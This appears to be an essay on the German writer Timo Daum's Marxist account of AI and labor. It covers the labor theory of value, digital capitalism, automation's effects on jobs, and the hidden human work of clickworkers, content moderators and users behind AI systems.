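# Timo Daum on AI, Labor and the Theory of Value

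## Timo Daum's writings and the Marxist terms he uses

Timo Daum, born in 1967, is a German physicist and writer who analyzes the digital economy using Karl Marx's concepts. He treats artificial intelligence as the newest way for companies such as Google and Amazon to turn data into profit. This leads him to ask whether AI replaces human labor or reorganizes it, what human labor AI depends on, and how automation affects a theory that traces all value to labor.

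According to *Timo Daum*, a profile by the German media-art organization Werkleitz, Daum studied in Karlsruhe and Hamburg, received a physics degree in 1994, and worked for almost 20 years as an IT developer, online designer and project manager. He also teaches business informatics at university level, and according to IPS Journal's *Timo Daum* he has been a fellow of the Social Science Research Center Berlin since 2020, in a group that studies digital mobility. So he is not an economist by training. He writes for the general public, and his best-known book came out in a series of *Flugschriften*, or pamphlets.

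Four of his texts matter most for AI and labor:

- *Das Kapital sind wir* ("We Are the Capital"), a critique of the digital economy, appeared in 2017 with the Hamburg publisher Edition Nautilus. A jury chose it from 187 submissions for a book prize worth €10,000, as Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Das politische Buch 2018* (2018) records. That document also contains Daum's acceptance speech, a compact statement of his views.
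- Daum (2018), in *Glaskugel der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Crystal Ball of Artificial Intelligence"), moved on from online platforms to AI. The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to Germany's Left Party, published this short paper online.
- *Die Künstliche Intelligenz des Kapitals* ("The Artificial Intelligence of Capital"), his book on AI, followed in 2019, again with Edition Nautilus.
- His chapter "Künstliche Intelligenz als vorerst letzte Maschine des digitalen Kapitals" (roughly, "AI as the latest machine of digital capital, for now") belongs to a 2019 collection edited by Butollo and Nuss, in *Marx und die Roboter*. The English edition has the title *Marx and the Robots*.

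The paper and the AI book both make the same political proposal, a "CERN for AI". CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva where Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web, and the web's basic technology has stayed free for anyone to use. Others had used the slogan to call for a European project that could compete with the United States and China. In a public talk, *A CERN for Artificial Intelligence*, Daum (2019) emphasized that CERN is a public institution and called for transparent AI that serves everyone.

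His latest dated book found for this report is *Die unsichtbare Hand des Plans* ("The Invisible Hand of the Plan"), a 2021 collection on economic planning that he edited with Sabine Nuss. *Planwirtschaft 2.0* (2021) reviews it. No statement by him on generative AI was found. His known position on AI dates from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

### Marx's theory of value

Daum assumes familiarity with Marx's vocabulary in his paper and speech. Marx set out his theory of value in *Capital*, whose first volume appeared in 1867. He starts from the commodity, a thing people make to sell. A loaf of bread is useful because someone can eat it, and it has a price. Marx held that it also has a value, distinct from its usefulness and price. This value is the socially necessary labor time the loaf represents, meaning the time it takes to make one with the usual equipment and average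 skill and effort. A loaf therefore does not have twice the value if a clumsy baker takes twice as long to make it.

Prices can differ from values, and Marx spent much of the third volume of *Capital* explaining how. It is easier to start by assuming, as he mostly does in the first volume, that things sell at their value.

In a hypothetical bakery, three bakers each work eight hours a day and together make 400 loaves. One hour of labor corresponds to €20 of value. Flour, electricity and other supplies cost €300 a day. The oven cost €60,000 and lasts 3,000 working days, so it loses €20 of value a day. Marx calls this kind of spending constant capital. Here it comes to €320 a day, which represents 16 hours of earlier work by farmers, millers and oven builders. The bakers' own 24 hours, the living labor, add €480. The day's bread therefore represents 40 hours, or €800, and each loaf represents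 six minutes, or €2.

Marx explains how the owner can make a profit when everything sells at its value by distinguishing labor from labor power. The bakers sell their labor power, the capacity to work for a day. Its value, like that of any other commodity, is the labor time needed to produce it, which here means the labor time needed to produce the food, housing and other things that keep a baker able to work. If these cost €80 a day, the equivalent of four hours' labor, the owner pays the three bakers €240 and gets €480 of new value in return. Marx calls the wage bill variable capital because this part of the owner's money grows during production, and he calls the extra €240 surplus value. The bakers aren't cheated in the ordinary sense, because they receive the full value of what they sold, but they spend half the day replacing their wages and the other half working for the owner.

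In a speech that the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung published, Daum recalls Marx's term "doubly free" for wage laborers. They are free from serfdom, so they may sell their labor power to whomever they like, but they are also free of property, so they have to sell it to someone.

In Marx's theory, only the bakers add new value, even though the bakery needs its oven just as much. The oven's value is fixed at the 3,000 hours of labor that went into building it, all of which the owner paid for. Over its life, the oven passes those hours on to the bread at one hour a day, and it can't pass on more. But bakers can work for longer than it takes to produce what they need to live. Software, however advanced, belongs in the same category as the oven.

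A better machine makes bread more plentiful, but this adds useful things, not value. Suppose new equipment lets one baker do the work of three and raises machine costs from €20 to €60 a day. The result depends on whether other bakeries have the equipment too.

| 400 loaves a day | Constant capital | Wages | Surplus value | Total | Per loaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | €320 | €240 | €240 | €800 | €2.00 |
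| One bakery automates first | €360 | €80 | €360 | €800 | €2.00 |
| Every bakery has automated | €360 | €80 | €80 | €520 | €1.30 |

The first bakery to automate still sells at €2, because the normal way of baking still sets the socially necessary time. It earns an extra profit at the expense of its slower rivals. Once they catch up, the normal time falls, the price follows it down, and the same 400 loaves yield a third of the original surplus value. Individual owners therefore have every reason to automate, although the result is that less living labor goes into each loaf. (Some Marxists have built predictions of capitalism's collapse on this, which Daum rejects.)

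Most economists today do not accept the labor theory of value. Since the 1870s, mainstream economists have explained prices by what buyers want and what sellers can supply. In their view, a machine earns a return because people value the additional output it makes possible. Critics can also argue that Marx's conclusion about machines is already in his definition, since an oven adds no value if value just means labor time. A Marxist would reply that the definition is useful because it explains where profit comes from and why firms fight over wages and hours. Daum does not enter this argument in the 2018 texts. Readers who reject the theory can still use his description of how digital firms make money, but his claims about surplus value will mean little to them.

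He also borrows Marx's picture of capital as a process that no one steers. The German word *Verwertung*, usually translated as "valorization", appears throughout his work and means putting money into production to get more money out. In the speech, Daum calls this the "brutally simple principle of more" and says that it drives owners as well as workers. His example is Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the US Congress in 2018. Daum thought Zuckerberg knew that he could not change the basis of his own business, and applied to him Marx's description of capitalists as the "personification of economic categories".

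Daum also borrows the term "general intellect" from Marx, who used it in notebooks of the 1850s for society's accumulated knowledge as a force of production. Daum applies it to what people write, share and discover online, knowledge that everyone creates together and platforms then license and sell. In the 2018 paper he complains that the best scientists, with the largest data collections in the world, use much of this shared knowledge mainly to find out what people will buy next.

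### Digital capitalism

Daum calls the economy he describes digital capitalism and defines it in the introduction to *Das Kapital sind wir*, which bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, has put online. In industrial capitalism, firms made money mainly by producing goods in factories and selling them. In digital capitalism, the main concern is organizing access to knowledge and information. Algorithms become the decisive means of production, data the central raw material, and information the chief commodity.

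The same introduction also uses the term in a second, more political sense, to describe a double resignation in which people accept that capitalism has no alternative and accept digital technology in the form Silicon Valley gives it. The economic sense is the one relevant to labor and value.

Daum's discussion of information elsewhere in the book partly explains why a company would sell access rather than sell a product as a factory does. In a 2019 review for the librarians' magazine BuB, Florian Ruhland quotes him on marginal cost, the cost of making one more copy, which is close to zero for a digital file. Daum argues that markets rest on ownership and scarcity, and that both are hard to maintain with digital information, so it gets harder to charge a price. Marx's terms lead to a similar conclusion, since a second loaf takes another six minutes of labor but a second copy of a song takes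 practically none. A company can still charge if it controls access, through an app store or a streaming subscription.

The companies that do this are platforms. In his 2018 paper, Daum borrows three features of platforms from the journalist Sascha Lobo: they act as go-betweens, tend toward monopoly, and make money from the activity of others. The tendency toward monopoly comes largely from network effects, since a network becomes more useful to each member as more people join.

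Daum regards digital capitalism as a new phase of capitalism, comparable to Fordism, the twentieth-century pattern of assembly lines, standardized goods and wages high enough for workers to buy them, named after the carmaker Henry Ford. Fordism changed how people worked and lived but did not abolish private ownership or profit, and Daum expects the same of digital capitalism. He cites the historian Tessa Morris-Suzuki, who wrote that the left tends either to deny that the information revolution has changed capitalism in any basic way or to see it as the system's death throes. Daum disagrees with both views. He also disagrees with Paul Mason and Jeremy Rifkin, who expect capitalism to give way gradually to something else. In the introduction on the bpb site, he writes that capitalism is intensifying rather than turning into post-capitalism.

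As evidence for a new phase, Daum pointed out in his speech that Amazon had overtaken the world's largest carmaker in research spending, and that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had become the five most powerful companies in the world within six years. The 2018 paper adds that the big data companies have many times the revenue and profit per employee of traditional ones. These facts show that wealth and investment have moved, but they are weaker evidence that information has replaced manufactured goods as the chief commodity, since Apple, one of the five, made most of its money in those years by selling phones.

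The idea also met resistance in the collection that contains Daum's own chapter. Wimmer (2019), who reviewed the collection in *Karl Marx und die Roboter*, reported that its 17 contributions mostly urge moderation and treat digitalization as a hesitant search process, not a great upheaval. Wimmer added that Marx would hardly have shared the current ideas about digital capitalism, because every app and AI system still needs chips, cables, servers and mines. I think this objection weakens the slogan more than the substance of the idea.

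 Daum's claim is about where the profits now concentrate, and that can be true while the mines and factories carry on.

Another difficulty is that "value" has two meanings here. To explain why platforms with few buildings or machines are worth so much on the stock market, Daum's paper cites the economist Nick Srnicek, who says the share price reflects the value of their data and large user base. This is value in the everyday business sense of what an investor will pay. In Marx's sense, a raw material such as the flour in the bakery has value only to the extent that labor went into producing it. Calling data a raw material therefore leaves open whether data have value in Marx's sense. That depends on whether the people who generate them, mostly unpaid users, are doing the relevant kind of labor.

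### Machine learning

When Daum writes about AI, he nearly always means machine learning. In this method, programmers give the system many examples, such as photographs with the names of the people in them, instead of writing out the rules for a task. The system adjusts its internal settings over many rounds until its answers fit. More examples generally produce better results, so the companies with the most data have an advantage.

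In Daum's account of digital capitalism, activity on platforms produces raw data, which he compares to iron ore, and machine learning refines it into information that a company can sell or use. He sums up the business model as a lot of data plus AI algorithms. One of his examples is Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, whose lead he attributes partly to its stock of training data. Another is Netflix, which sorts its films and series into 2,000 categories and logs the viewing habits of 250 million accounts.

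Daum overstates how well Netflix can predict what people will watch. About 80 percent of what people watch there was recommended by the service, and he concludes that Netflix can predict four out of five choices before viewers know them. But recommendations also influence choices, because people often pick from what is on the screen. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of the viewing is due to good prediction and how much to good placement.

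In the paper, Daum also stresses how narrow these systems were. He borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Pat Langley and likens them to savants, gifted in one field and useless outside it. That was a fair description in 2018, but it does not fit the models behind today's chatbots, which can write essays, translate them and produce working computer code. Those models still learn from data, and they need far more of it than the systems Daum described.

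## Whether AI replaces human labor or reorganizes it

People who say that AI replaces human labor may mean any of four things. The bakery example, in which new equipment lets one baker do the work of three, helps distinguish them.

- A machine takes over a task. It kneads the dough, which a baker used to do by hand.
- A job disappears. The owner dismisses two of the three bakers.
- Total employment falls. The two bakers find no other work, and no firm elsewhere takes on anyone in their place.
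- Paid work ends. Machines do nearly everything more cheaply than people, so hardly anyone can live by selling labor power. This is the end-of-work thesis.

None of these follows automatically from the one above it. If cheaper bread triples sales, the owner keeps all three bakers. If sales stay flat, the dismissed bakers may still find work driving vans or nursing. A country can have high unemployment for decades without paid work ending.

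In his English-language essay *Capitalism as a service*, Daum writes that competition forces firms to replace living labor with machines, robots and algorithms. His example is Google search, where programmers write the algorithm once and it then handles a billion queries a day without an employee processing any of them. He calls the contribution of living labor to this kind of production "negligible". One more query does take practically no more work, but "negligible" is too strong, since Google's engineers keep rewriting the algorithm and its parent company, Alphabet, employed nearly 100,000 people at the end of 2018.

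In his May 2018 speech at the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Daum said that capital once needed masses of workers for its factories and now needs them less and less. Katarina Barley, then Germany's justice minister, spoke at the same ceremony and took him to be saying that work will run out. She wasn't convinced, because people had predicted this in every industrial revolution and it had never happened. She also pointed to useful work that nobody was doing, and said she would rather have staff in subway stations than cameras. Someone would have to pay for those staff, as she acknowledged, so there can be too few jobs even when there is plenty of work to do.

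But in Daum's speech, millions of people still work, as Uber drivers, self-employed creatives and clickworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). He calls them "doubly free entrepreneurs", after Marx's doubly free wage laborers. They make their own business decisions, but they own little besides their skills and have to accept the platform's terms. One of his examples is a Chinese government plan to turn nearly two million coal and steel workers into self-employed drivers on DiDi, China's counterpart to Uber. In *Unter Strom*, an interview with Dietrich for the German magazine *fluter*, he also said that platforms such as Uber, Amazon and the delivery service Foodora were creating a new class of micro-workers.

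So Daum expects wage employment to shrink and other kinds of work to grow. It is less clear whether he thinks paid work could end altogether. In the English essay he takes up a scenario from Marx's notebooks in which technology eliminates almost all labor, and he thinks we will most likely see it develop. But he firmly disputes that capitalism would then end.

This makes his view hard to check against job statistics. Labor force surveys count a self-employed driver as employed. If a company dismisses a thousand drivers and they come back as contractors, wage labor shrinks without any change in total employment.

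### AI as an assembly line

If people keep working, but in new ways, it matters who controls the work. In his 2018 paper, Daum names three uses for AI: evaluating large amounts of data, making more money from users' unpaid activity, and monitoring digital workers. He compares this with the assembly line, which he says was and still is both a way to rationalize production and an instrument of power in the factory.

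The moving assembly line that Ford introduced in 1913 fits this description. It cut the time for assembling a Model T chassis from about twelve hours to about an hour and a half. It also took away workers' control over their pace, because they had to finish before the next car arrived and managers could speed up the line. Cars became so cheap, and sales grew so fast, that Ford hired many more people, for work that was simpler and more tightly controlled.

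In his speech, Daum called algorithms the assembly lines of the new information industries. A ride-hailing app assigns trips and sets fares, and drivers with bad ratings can lose access to it. Factory workers can see how fast the line is moving, but Daum stressed that people who work this way can't see how the algorithms operate.

Elaine Graham-Leigh, who reviewed *Marx and the Robots* for the British socialist website Counterfire, found similar evidence in other chapters. She called Felix Gnisa's account of how Uber monitors and rates its drivers "chilling". She also suggested that talk of replacement can itself discipline workers, because someone who expects a robot to replace them soon is less likely to refuse a fitness tracker that lets managers follow their movements around the office.

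According to her review, the collection also has evidence that firms often find it cheaper to reorganize labor than to replace it. Kim Moody argued that robots had eliminated some manufacturing jobs, but that manufacturers had gained more productivity by getting more out of their existing workers. Automation needs a large investment, and managers make it only if they expect it to be profitable. They may not always be even that careful, since Sabine Pfeiffer quoted a manufacturer of lightweight robots who said that a managing director often buys one because a golf buddy already has one. Wimmer summed up the collection's message as worse jobs, not less work. Daum's speech only partly fits that summary, since he also thinks capital needs fewer wage workers.

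The comparison with the assembly line doesn't fit every use of AI, because an assembly line needs workers. A machine that does the whole job has no workers to speed up, and is closer to the combine harvester, which replaced most of the people who harvested grain. Whether AI "reorganizes" labor therefore depends partly on how much of a job it can do alone.

In the title of his 2019 chapter, which Pluto Press published in English in 2022, Daum calls AI the latest machine of digital capitalism "for now". In his 2018 paper, he describes AI as the newest innovation of digital capitalism and the logical next step after big data and user-generated content. He does not explain "for now" there, but the phrase fits a view of AI as one machine in a series, with others to follow.

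### Less work as a goal

Daum does not want to protect jobs from machines. In the speech he quoted Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who thought it degrading to give a person a repetitive factory task that uses less than a millionth of the brain's abilities. Daum concluded that people should stop competing with machines for jobs. He joked that he supported full employment for those who are best at the work, and said that machines should do any work they can.

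People who live on wages can hardly welcome this unless they have another income. *Das Kapital sind wir* has a chapter on unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Ruhland, reviewing the book for BuB, thought the chapter rather out of place, but reported that Daum would entirely welcome it if digitalization helped to separate work from income. Barley wrote that Daum supports a basic income in principle but asks how to stop capital from using it to exploit people even more.

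If a delivery courier needs €1,500 a month to live and receives a basic income of €1,000, the courier can get by on a job that pays €500. A platform can then cut the fees it pays and leave taxpayers to cover the rest. If the basic income is the full €1,500, the courier can turn the job down. A basic income may therefore subsidize bad employers unless it is enough to live on.

Daum (2018), in *Erwerbsarbeit, Grundeinkommen und die Dynamik des digitalen Kapitalismus*, proposed a variant he called a *Grundauskommen*, a play on *Einkommen* (income) and *Auskommen* (having enough to live on). He wanted to build it on public services that let everyone take part in society, so that people could tell work that gives them dignity from work they do only for the money. Public services alone would not solve the courier's problem. Free housing or transport, like cash, would let people get by on lower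 wages, so an employer could still try to pay less.

Daum supports the goal of working less. He expects machines to save labor, but he doubts that the people they displace will get free time in return under capitalism.

### Driverless taxis

The taxi trade is a useful case because platforms reorganized it first and AI is now automating it. In the 2018 paper, Daum cited Waymo's launch that December as the start of commercial, fully automated driving. This was premature, because Waymo still put a trained employee behind the wheel then and opened driverless rides to the general public only in October 2020. Today its driverless cars carry paying passengers in several US cities.

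Those cars no longer need a driver, but the fleet still needs workers. When a Waymo car's software can't interpret something, such as an improvised road closure, it can send a query to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path, but the software still does the driving. Other workers clean, charge and repair the cars and manage the fleet. Some of these jobs are new, and some are work that taxi drivers used to do between fares.

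An example with invented numbers shows how this can affect employment. Suppose 100 taxis each run 20 hours a day. With drivers working ten-hour shifts, they need 200 shifts a day. Now suppose the taxis are driverless and one remote assistant can look after 20 of them. Remote assistance then takes ten shifts a day, and suppose cleaning, charging, repairs and management take another 30. The same rides now need 40 shifts, so people would have to take five times as many rides to keep employment where it was. If an assistant can look after only two cars, the fleet needs 130 shifts, which saves 70 shifts a day instead of 160.

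The remaining jobs also differ from the ones Daum described. An Uber driver is usually self-employed and supplies the car. A driverless fleet needs a company to buy the cars and hire staff or contractors to look after them. So automation may partly reverse the shift to self-employment that platforms caused. The Chinese steelworkers who were supposed to become DiDi drivers could be displaced a second time. Remote assistants, unlike drivers, can also work from countries with lower wages.

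### The case for replacement

In 2018, Daum described all AI as narrow. A driverless taxi still fits that description, since it can't do the company's accounts. This narrowness protects employment because firms need a separate system for every task, and a worker who loses one task can move to another that no machine does yet.

The AI agents of 2026 are much less narrow. An agent is a program that uses other software to carry out jobs with many steps. Agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the same model can draft a contract or analyze sales figures. Workers who move to a new task may find that an agent can already do it.

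The cost argument is weaker too, because Moody was writing about machinery that firms have to pay for years in advance, whereas they can rent an agent by the month. In their magazine feature *99 %*, Kromp and Gulnerits (2025) raise the prospect of replacing an employee with a $20 subscription or a free model. They also report a warning by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that AI and robots could replace 99 percent of jobs within a few years, from office work to the skilled trades. His forecast is doubtful for the trades, since replacing a plumber would take a cheap and reliable robot as well as software.

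Philipp Humm makes a Marxist version of the argument in *KI als das Ende der Lohnarbeit?* (2026), an essay in the German political monthly *Blätter*. He argues that AI potentially lets firms increase production without human labor, and that paid work then loses its power to integrate people into society. Jobs give people income, social insurance and status, and they give employers a reason to listen to workers. Humm fears that civilization will decay without radical democratic reform.

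Humm does not expect capitalism to collapse. He warns against describing the West as a system in final decline and says that, by its own standards, it works with uncanny efficiency. Daum agrees, and both think capital can manage with fewer wage workers, but they differ over what happens to the workers it no longer needs. Daum saw platforms putting people to work in new ways. But the freelance designers and clickworkers he had in mind work on screens and follow written instructions, which is the kind of work AI agents do best. If agents take it over, far less will remain of the new forms of labor his account relies on.

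In *KI nimmt uns nicht die Jobs, sondern die Löhne*, published in the German edition of the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Teles (2026) argues instead that AI will probably create more jobs than it destroys in the short run. But he expects employers to use it to devalue work and push down wages unless workers fight for public control. For example, if software lets a beginner translate nearly as well as an expert, an agency can try to pay everyone a beginner's rate without dismissing anyone.

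Teles also recalls earlier alarms, including the books of Rifkin and Viviane Forrester in the 1990s and a 2013 Oxford study that put 47 percent of US jobs at risk from computerization. The study estimated which jobs computers might be able to do, which readers can easily mistake for a forecast of unemployment. Still, the earlier false alarms concerned machines with narrower abilities, so they are only weak evidence that the current alarm about AI is also false.

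Florian Butollo, an economic sociologist who co-edited the collection containing Daum's chapter, argues in the German magazine Surplus that AI will not make work superfluous and that an era of labor shortage is beginning. Germany's large postwar generations are retiring, and fewer young people are following them. A general shortage should raise wages, which is hard to reconcile with Teles's prediction. But they could both be right about different occupations, since hospitals can be short of nurses while copywriters' fees fall sharply.

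In *Automatisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, Benanav attributes bad jobs mainly to weak demand for labor rather than to technology. He argues that demand is weak because industry around the world has too much capacity and growth has slowed. People without savings can't stay unemployed for long, so they take insecure work. If Benanav is right, slow growth explains many of the driving and clickwork jobs that Daum attributes to digital capitalism.

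### Evidence on jobs and output

According to another article in Surplus, AI has eliminated fewer jobs than expected but makes it harder to start a career. A further Surplus article reports research showing that AI can raise wages under the right conditions, so the pay cuts Teles predicts won't necessarily happen everywhere.

Counting the layoffs that companies blame on AI would not show whether AI replaces labor or reorganizes it, because the count depends on what companies choose to announce. Executives may blame AI for cuts with other causes, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales, or they may cut jobs because of AI without saying so. The count also leaves out people whom firms would have hired if not for AI, and this is how beginners would be affected.

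AI also creates jobs in building data centers, but these don't fully make up for jobs lost elsewhere, since few laid-off graphic designers become electricians. The construction jobs come from investment in AI, whatever effect the finished systems later have on employment, and running a data center takes far fewer people than building it. Rifkin, whom Daum criticizes, predicts a similar sequence in Deutsche Telekom's *Interview with Jeremy Rifkin*. He expects two generations of massive employment in building digital infrastructure, followed between 2040 and 2050 by a highly automated economy with small supervisory workforces. A construction boom would therefore be consistent with both his forecast and Butollo's.

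Output figures from inside a firm need the same care. Suppose a software company orders its developers to use AI and make twice as many code changes, and they do. They may still not have done twice as much useful work, because developers can meet the target by splitting one change into two or adding harmless but useless changes. Some of the increase could also come from the order rather than from AI, much as a foreman could get more cars built by speeding up the assembly line.

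Even if AI really doubled each developer's output, the number of future jobs would depend on how much software the company wants to produce. It would need half as many developers to produce the same amount as before, but if it could sell twice as much, it would need all of them and might also need more people to check the code.

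## The human labor behind AI

AI also takes a lot of human work to build and run. Many of the examples that machine learning systems learn from are of little use until a person has labeled them. Mühlhoff (2019) argued that deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind the current boom, depends on training and test data that companies obtain through human participation. Some participants work for pay, and others take part without knowing it.

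| Kind of work | Who does it | Who pays | Where it enters an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickwork and data labeling | Freelancers on platforms, staff of outsourcing firms | AI developers and carmakers, often through intermediaries | Before launch, as training examples; later, as checks on the output |
| Content moderation | Mostly staff of subcontractors | Social media and AI companies | When a filter can't settle a case, and when the decision then helps to train the filter |
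| Ordinary use of apps and devices | Anyone who uses them | Nobody | While the product is running, as new examples and feedback |

### Clickwork and data labeling

To tell a red traffic light from a green one, a self-driving car's software needs thousands of street photos in which people have marked the color of each light. During training, the system's predictions have to match these labels. To train chatbots, clickworkers complete sentences or rate answers.

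The sociologist Antonio Casilli has studied these workers in Europe, Africa and Latin America with the research team DiPLab. In *Je weiter der Ausbau der künstlichen Intelligenz voranschreitet* (2024), an interview with Nikolas Kill for the German journal Soziopolis, he divides their tasks into training, checking and imitation. Training tasks, such as marking traffic lights, mostly come before a product goes on sale. Checking continues afterwards. If someone asks a voice assistant about the weather in Lyon while a washing machine is running, a clickworker may have to check whether the software understood. In imitation, people do the work customers think the software is doing. Casilli's example is Google Duplex, a 2018 service that phoned businesses to make reservations. He says people made or helped with about 40 percent of its calls.

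Daum names clickworkers in his speech, and he joked to Dietrich that Marx, after taking a selfie and understanding how Google works, would start a fourth volume of *Capital* and try to organize the clickworkers on the side. But Daum leaves them out of his 2018 paper on AI, where they would matter most. He points to Waymo's training data there without mentioning that someone has to label them. In his iron ore comparison, this labeling is a part of the refining that people do by hand. According to Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Crowdwork* (2019), carmakers' demand for precise training data had been rising sharply since 2017, and workers around the world were producing the data for one to two euros an hour.

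Pay is similar on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies post small tasks for anyone to take. In a study published in 2018, Kotaro Hara and colleagues recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks there. Median pay was about $2 an hour, counting the unpaid time workers spent looking for tasks or doing work that clients rejected. Only 4 percent earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The workers had chosen to install the researchers' tracking software, so they may not be typical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap between their pay and the minimum wage.

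*»Künstliche Künstliche Intelligenz«*, an article in the German journal PROKLA, applies Marx's idea of alienation to the same platform. Alienated workers have no control over what they make and little connection to it. Someone who spends an evening drawing boxes around pedestrians may never learn whether the pictures are for a car or a military drone. The article describes "virtual assembly lines" of small, monotonous tasks, similar to Daum's comparison of algorithms with the assembly line.

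Casilli's team found large differences between countries. In France and Germany, clickworkers tend to be well educated and want extra income. They can make a few hundred euros a month. In Venezuela, where average income was five to eight dollars a day, people could double their earnings with tasks that paid a few cents each. In Madagascar, workers made up to €90 or €100 a month, slightly less than the average wage and too little to live on in the capital. The team conducted several hundred interviews in Venezuela and Madagascar and handed out thousands of questionnaires. In Madagascar it concentrated on established companies, so workers at less reputable ones may well earn less. Many of the people the team met were overqualified, including one with a doctorate.

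Nobody knows how many clickworkers there are. Casilli told Kill that Appen and TELUS, two of the largest platforms, each have several million, but the same person can sign up with both. On the other hand, he met Venezuelan families who took turns, first the father, then the daughter, then the grandmother, so a company may count three people as one worker.

It can also be hard to tell who the employer is. One person who worked on a voice assistant for Microsoft told Casilli's team that the company had contacted a Chinese platform, which turned to a Japanese recruitment platform, which hired a Spanish subcontractor, which had contracts with clickworkers in France. Casilli also describes a French company, Click and Walk, with at least 200,000 such workers. A court ruled that it had to register them as employees, but France's highest court of appeal overturned the decision.

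### Content moderation

Content moderators decide which posts a platform should remove. *Inside content moderation* (2025), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, explains that software does the first sorting and passes unclear or sensitive cases to people. This is supposed to give moderators more time for hard decisions, but the software often misjudges context. A word that is harmless slang in one country can be an insult in another. Each time a moderator settles such a case, the company gains an example it can use to train the software.

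Most moderators work for subcontractors such as Sama and Majorel, not directly for Meta or TikTok. Kloiber (2024) gives this as one reason why there are no exact figures on how many moderators there are, in *Putzkräfte der digitalen Plattformen* ("cleaners of the digital platforms"). Many develop psychological illnesses such as post-traumatic stress disorder. Casilli considers moderators the group most at risk, because they may have to look at thousands of pornographic or violent images a day, but he warns against treating their experience as typical of clickwork.

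Chatbots also depend on this work. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Kenyan employees of Sama had labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such text. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Sama said the higher rate also covered its other costs.

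The Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project that began publishing in 2024, had about fifteen workers investigate their own workplaces. Its model was a questionnaire that Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. The participants included platform workers in Venezuela and Syria, employees of outsourcing firms in Kenya and moderators in Germany, as the German news site netzpolitik.org reports under *Commercial Content Moderation*. The group was too small and hand-picked to show what data workers earn on average, but this approach can reveal things that surveys miss, since many of these workers have signed confidentiality agreements and may talk more freely to a colleague than to a visiting academic.

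Daum devoted a section of *Das Kapital sind wir* to content moderation, in the chapter "Wer sind die Roboter?" ("Who Are the Robots?"). He does not return to the subject in the 2018 paper, where the people who keep AI running are almost always its users.

### Users as unpaid workers

Facebook's users are something like customers, Daum told Dietrich, but they are also unpaid workers, because they supply the data that the platform makes money with. For AI products he relies on Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler, two researchers who mapped everything that goes into an Amazon Echo, from lithium to data. The owner of such a smart speaker has several roles at once:

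- As a consumer, the owner buys the device.
- As a resource, the owner supplies voice commands that the company can use as training data.
- As a worker, the owner gives free feedback, for example by repeating a command that the speaker got wrong.
- As a product, the owner has habits and preferences that the company can sell to advertisers as a profile.

Casilli (2025) shows in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* that parts of this combination are older, although Crawford and Joler called it completely new. In the 1970s, the media scholar Dallas Smythe argued that audiences work for advertisers by watching commercials, and customers have long assembled their own furniture. But watching television did not make the sets work better. Casilli's clearest digital example is reCAPTCHA, the test in which website visitors prove they are human by reading distorted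 text or picking out objects in photos. Their answers helped Google digitize books and Waymo improve its cars.

I find reCAPTCHA a stronger case than the Echo. If website visitors didn't identify the objects, Google would have to pay a clickworker to do it, whereas a person who asks an Echo to play a song is mainly getting music.

Daum's own example is face recognition. On an iPhone, a user can select a person in one photo and start a slideshow of all the others in which that person appears, and he was impressed that such software worked even on blurred or ten-year-old pictures. He describes a cycle in which users' data feed a service, users help to improve it, and the company returns the better version to them. At Facebook, the steps were roughly these:

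1. Users uploaded photos, and people labeled the faces with names. Facebook's researchers trained DeepFace, a system they presented in 2014, on about four million such photos of some 4,000 people.
2. In training, the model learned to turn each face into a list of numbers, so that two photos of the same person produced similar lists.
3. When someone uploaded a new photo, the software compared its numbers with those of the user's friends and suggested a name. The user confirmed or corrected it. A correction is especially useful for training, because it shows where the model goes wrong.
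4. Facebook could retrain the model on these answers and offer the same users better suggestions. They paid by looking at advertisements.

The cycle fits the iPhone less well, because Apple does this matching on the phone itself. The cycle can also end, although Daum calls it "eternal". After lawsuits over privacy, Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021 and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people.

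As a hypothetical example, suppose a million users each confirm or correct five names in such a cycle, taking two seconds per answer. The company gets five million labels for about 2,800 hours of work. At the one to two euros an hour that labelers for the car industry earned, this would cost between €2,800 and €5,600, a trivial sum for a company of Facebook's size. But it could not have bought these labels from clickworkers at any price, because a clickworker in Madagascar can't recognize a user's relatives. "Unpaid workers" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the users, who contributed a great deal of knowledge but very little time, whether or not their activity creates value in Marx's sense.

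Casilli mentions the artist Laurel Ptak's *Wages for Facebook* (2014), which borrows from the feminist demand for wages for housework. At €2 an hour, such wages would give each user in the example about half a cent. Rather than ask for wages, Daum told Dietrich that the slogan should be "our data belong to everyone", not "my data belong to me". He praised Barcelona, which uses data from its public bike-sharing system to plan traffic. In Berlin, where private companies rented out the bikes, he thought the city had no idea what was happening on its own streets.

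Generative AI has added another group of unpaid contributors, the people whose books, pictures and posts developers have used to train it. The writer Naomi Klein called this robbery in 2023. Dingeldey, in *Das Recht auf Faulheit im Lichte Künstlicher Intelligenz*, replies that the observation wasn't new. He cites a 2019 chapter in which Daum wrote that a digital industry was selling the general intellect as a proprietary service, and that AI let companies profit by reusing works people had made.

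That part of Daum's analysis has aged better than his emphasis on platforms' own users. In 2018, he thought the combination of DeepMind's expertise and Google's data was unbeatable. But ChatGPT came from OpenAI, which had no search engine or social network to collect data from. Its models learned largely from text that people had put online for other reasons.

### Can AI do this work itself?

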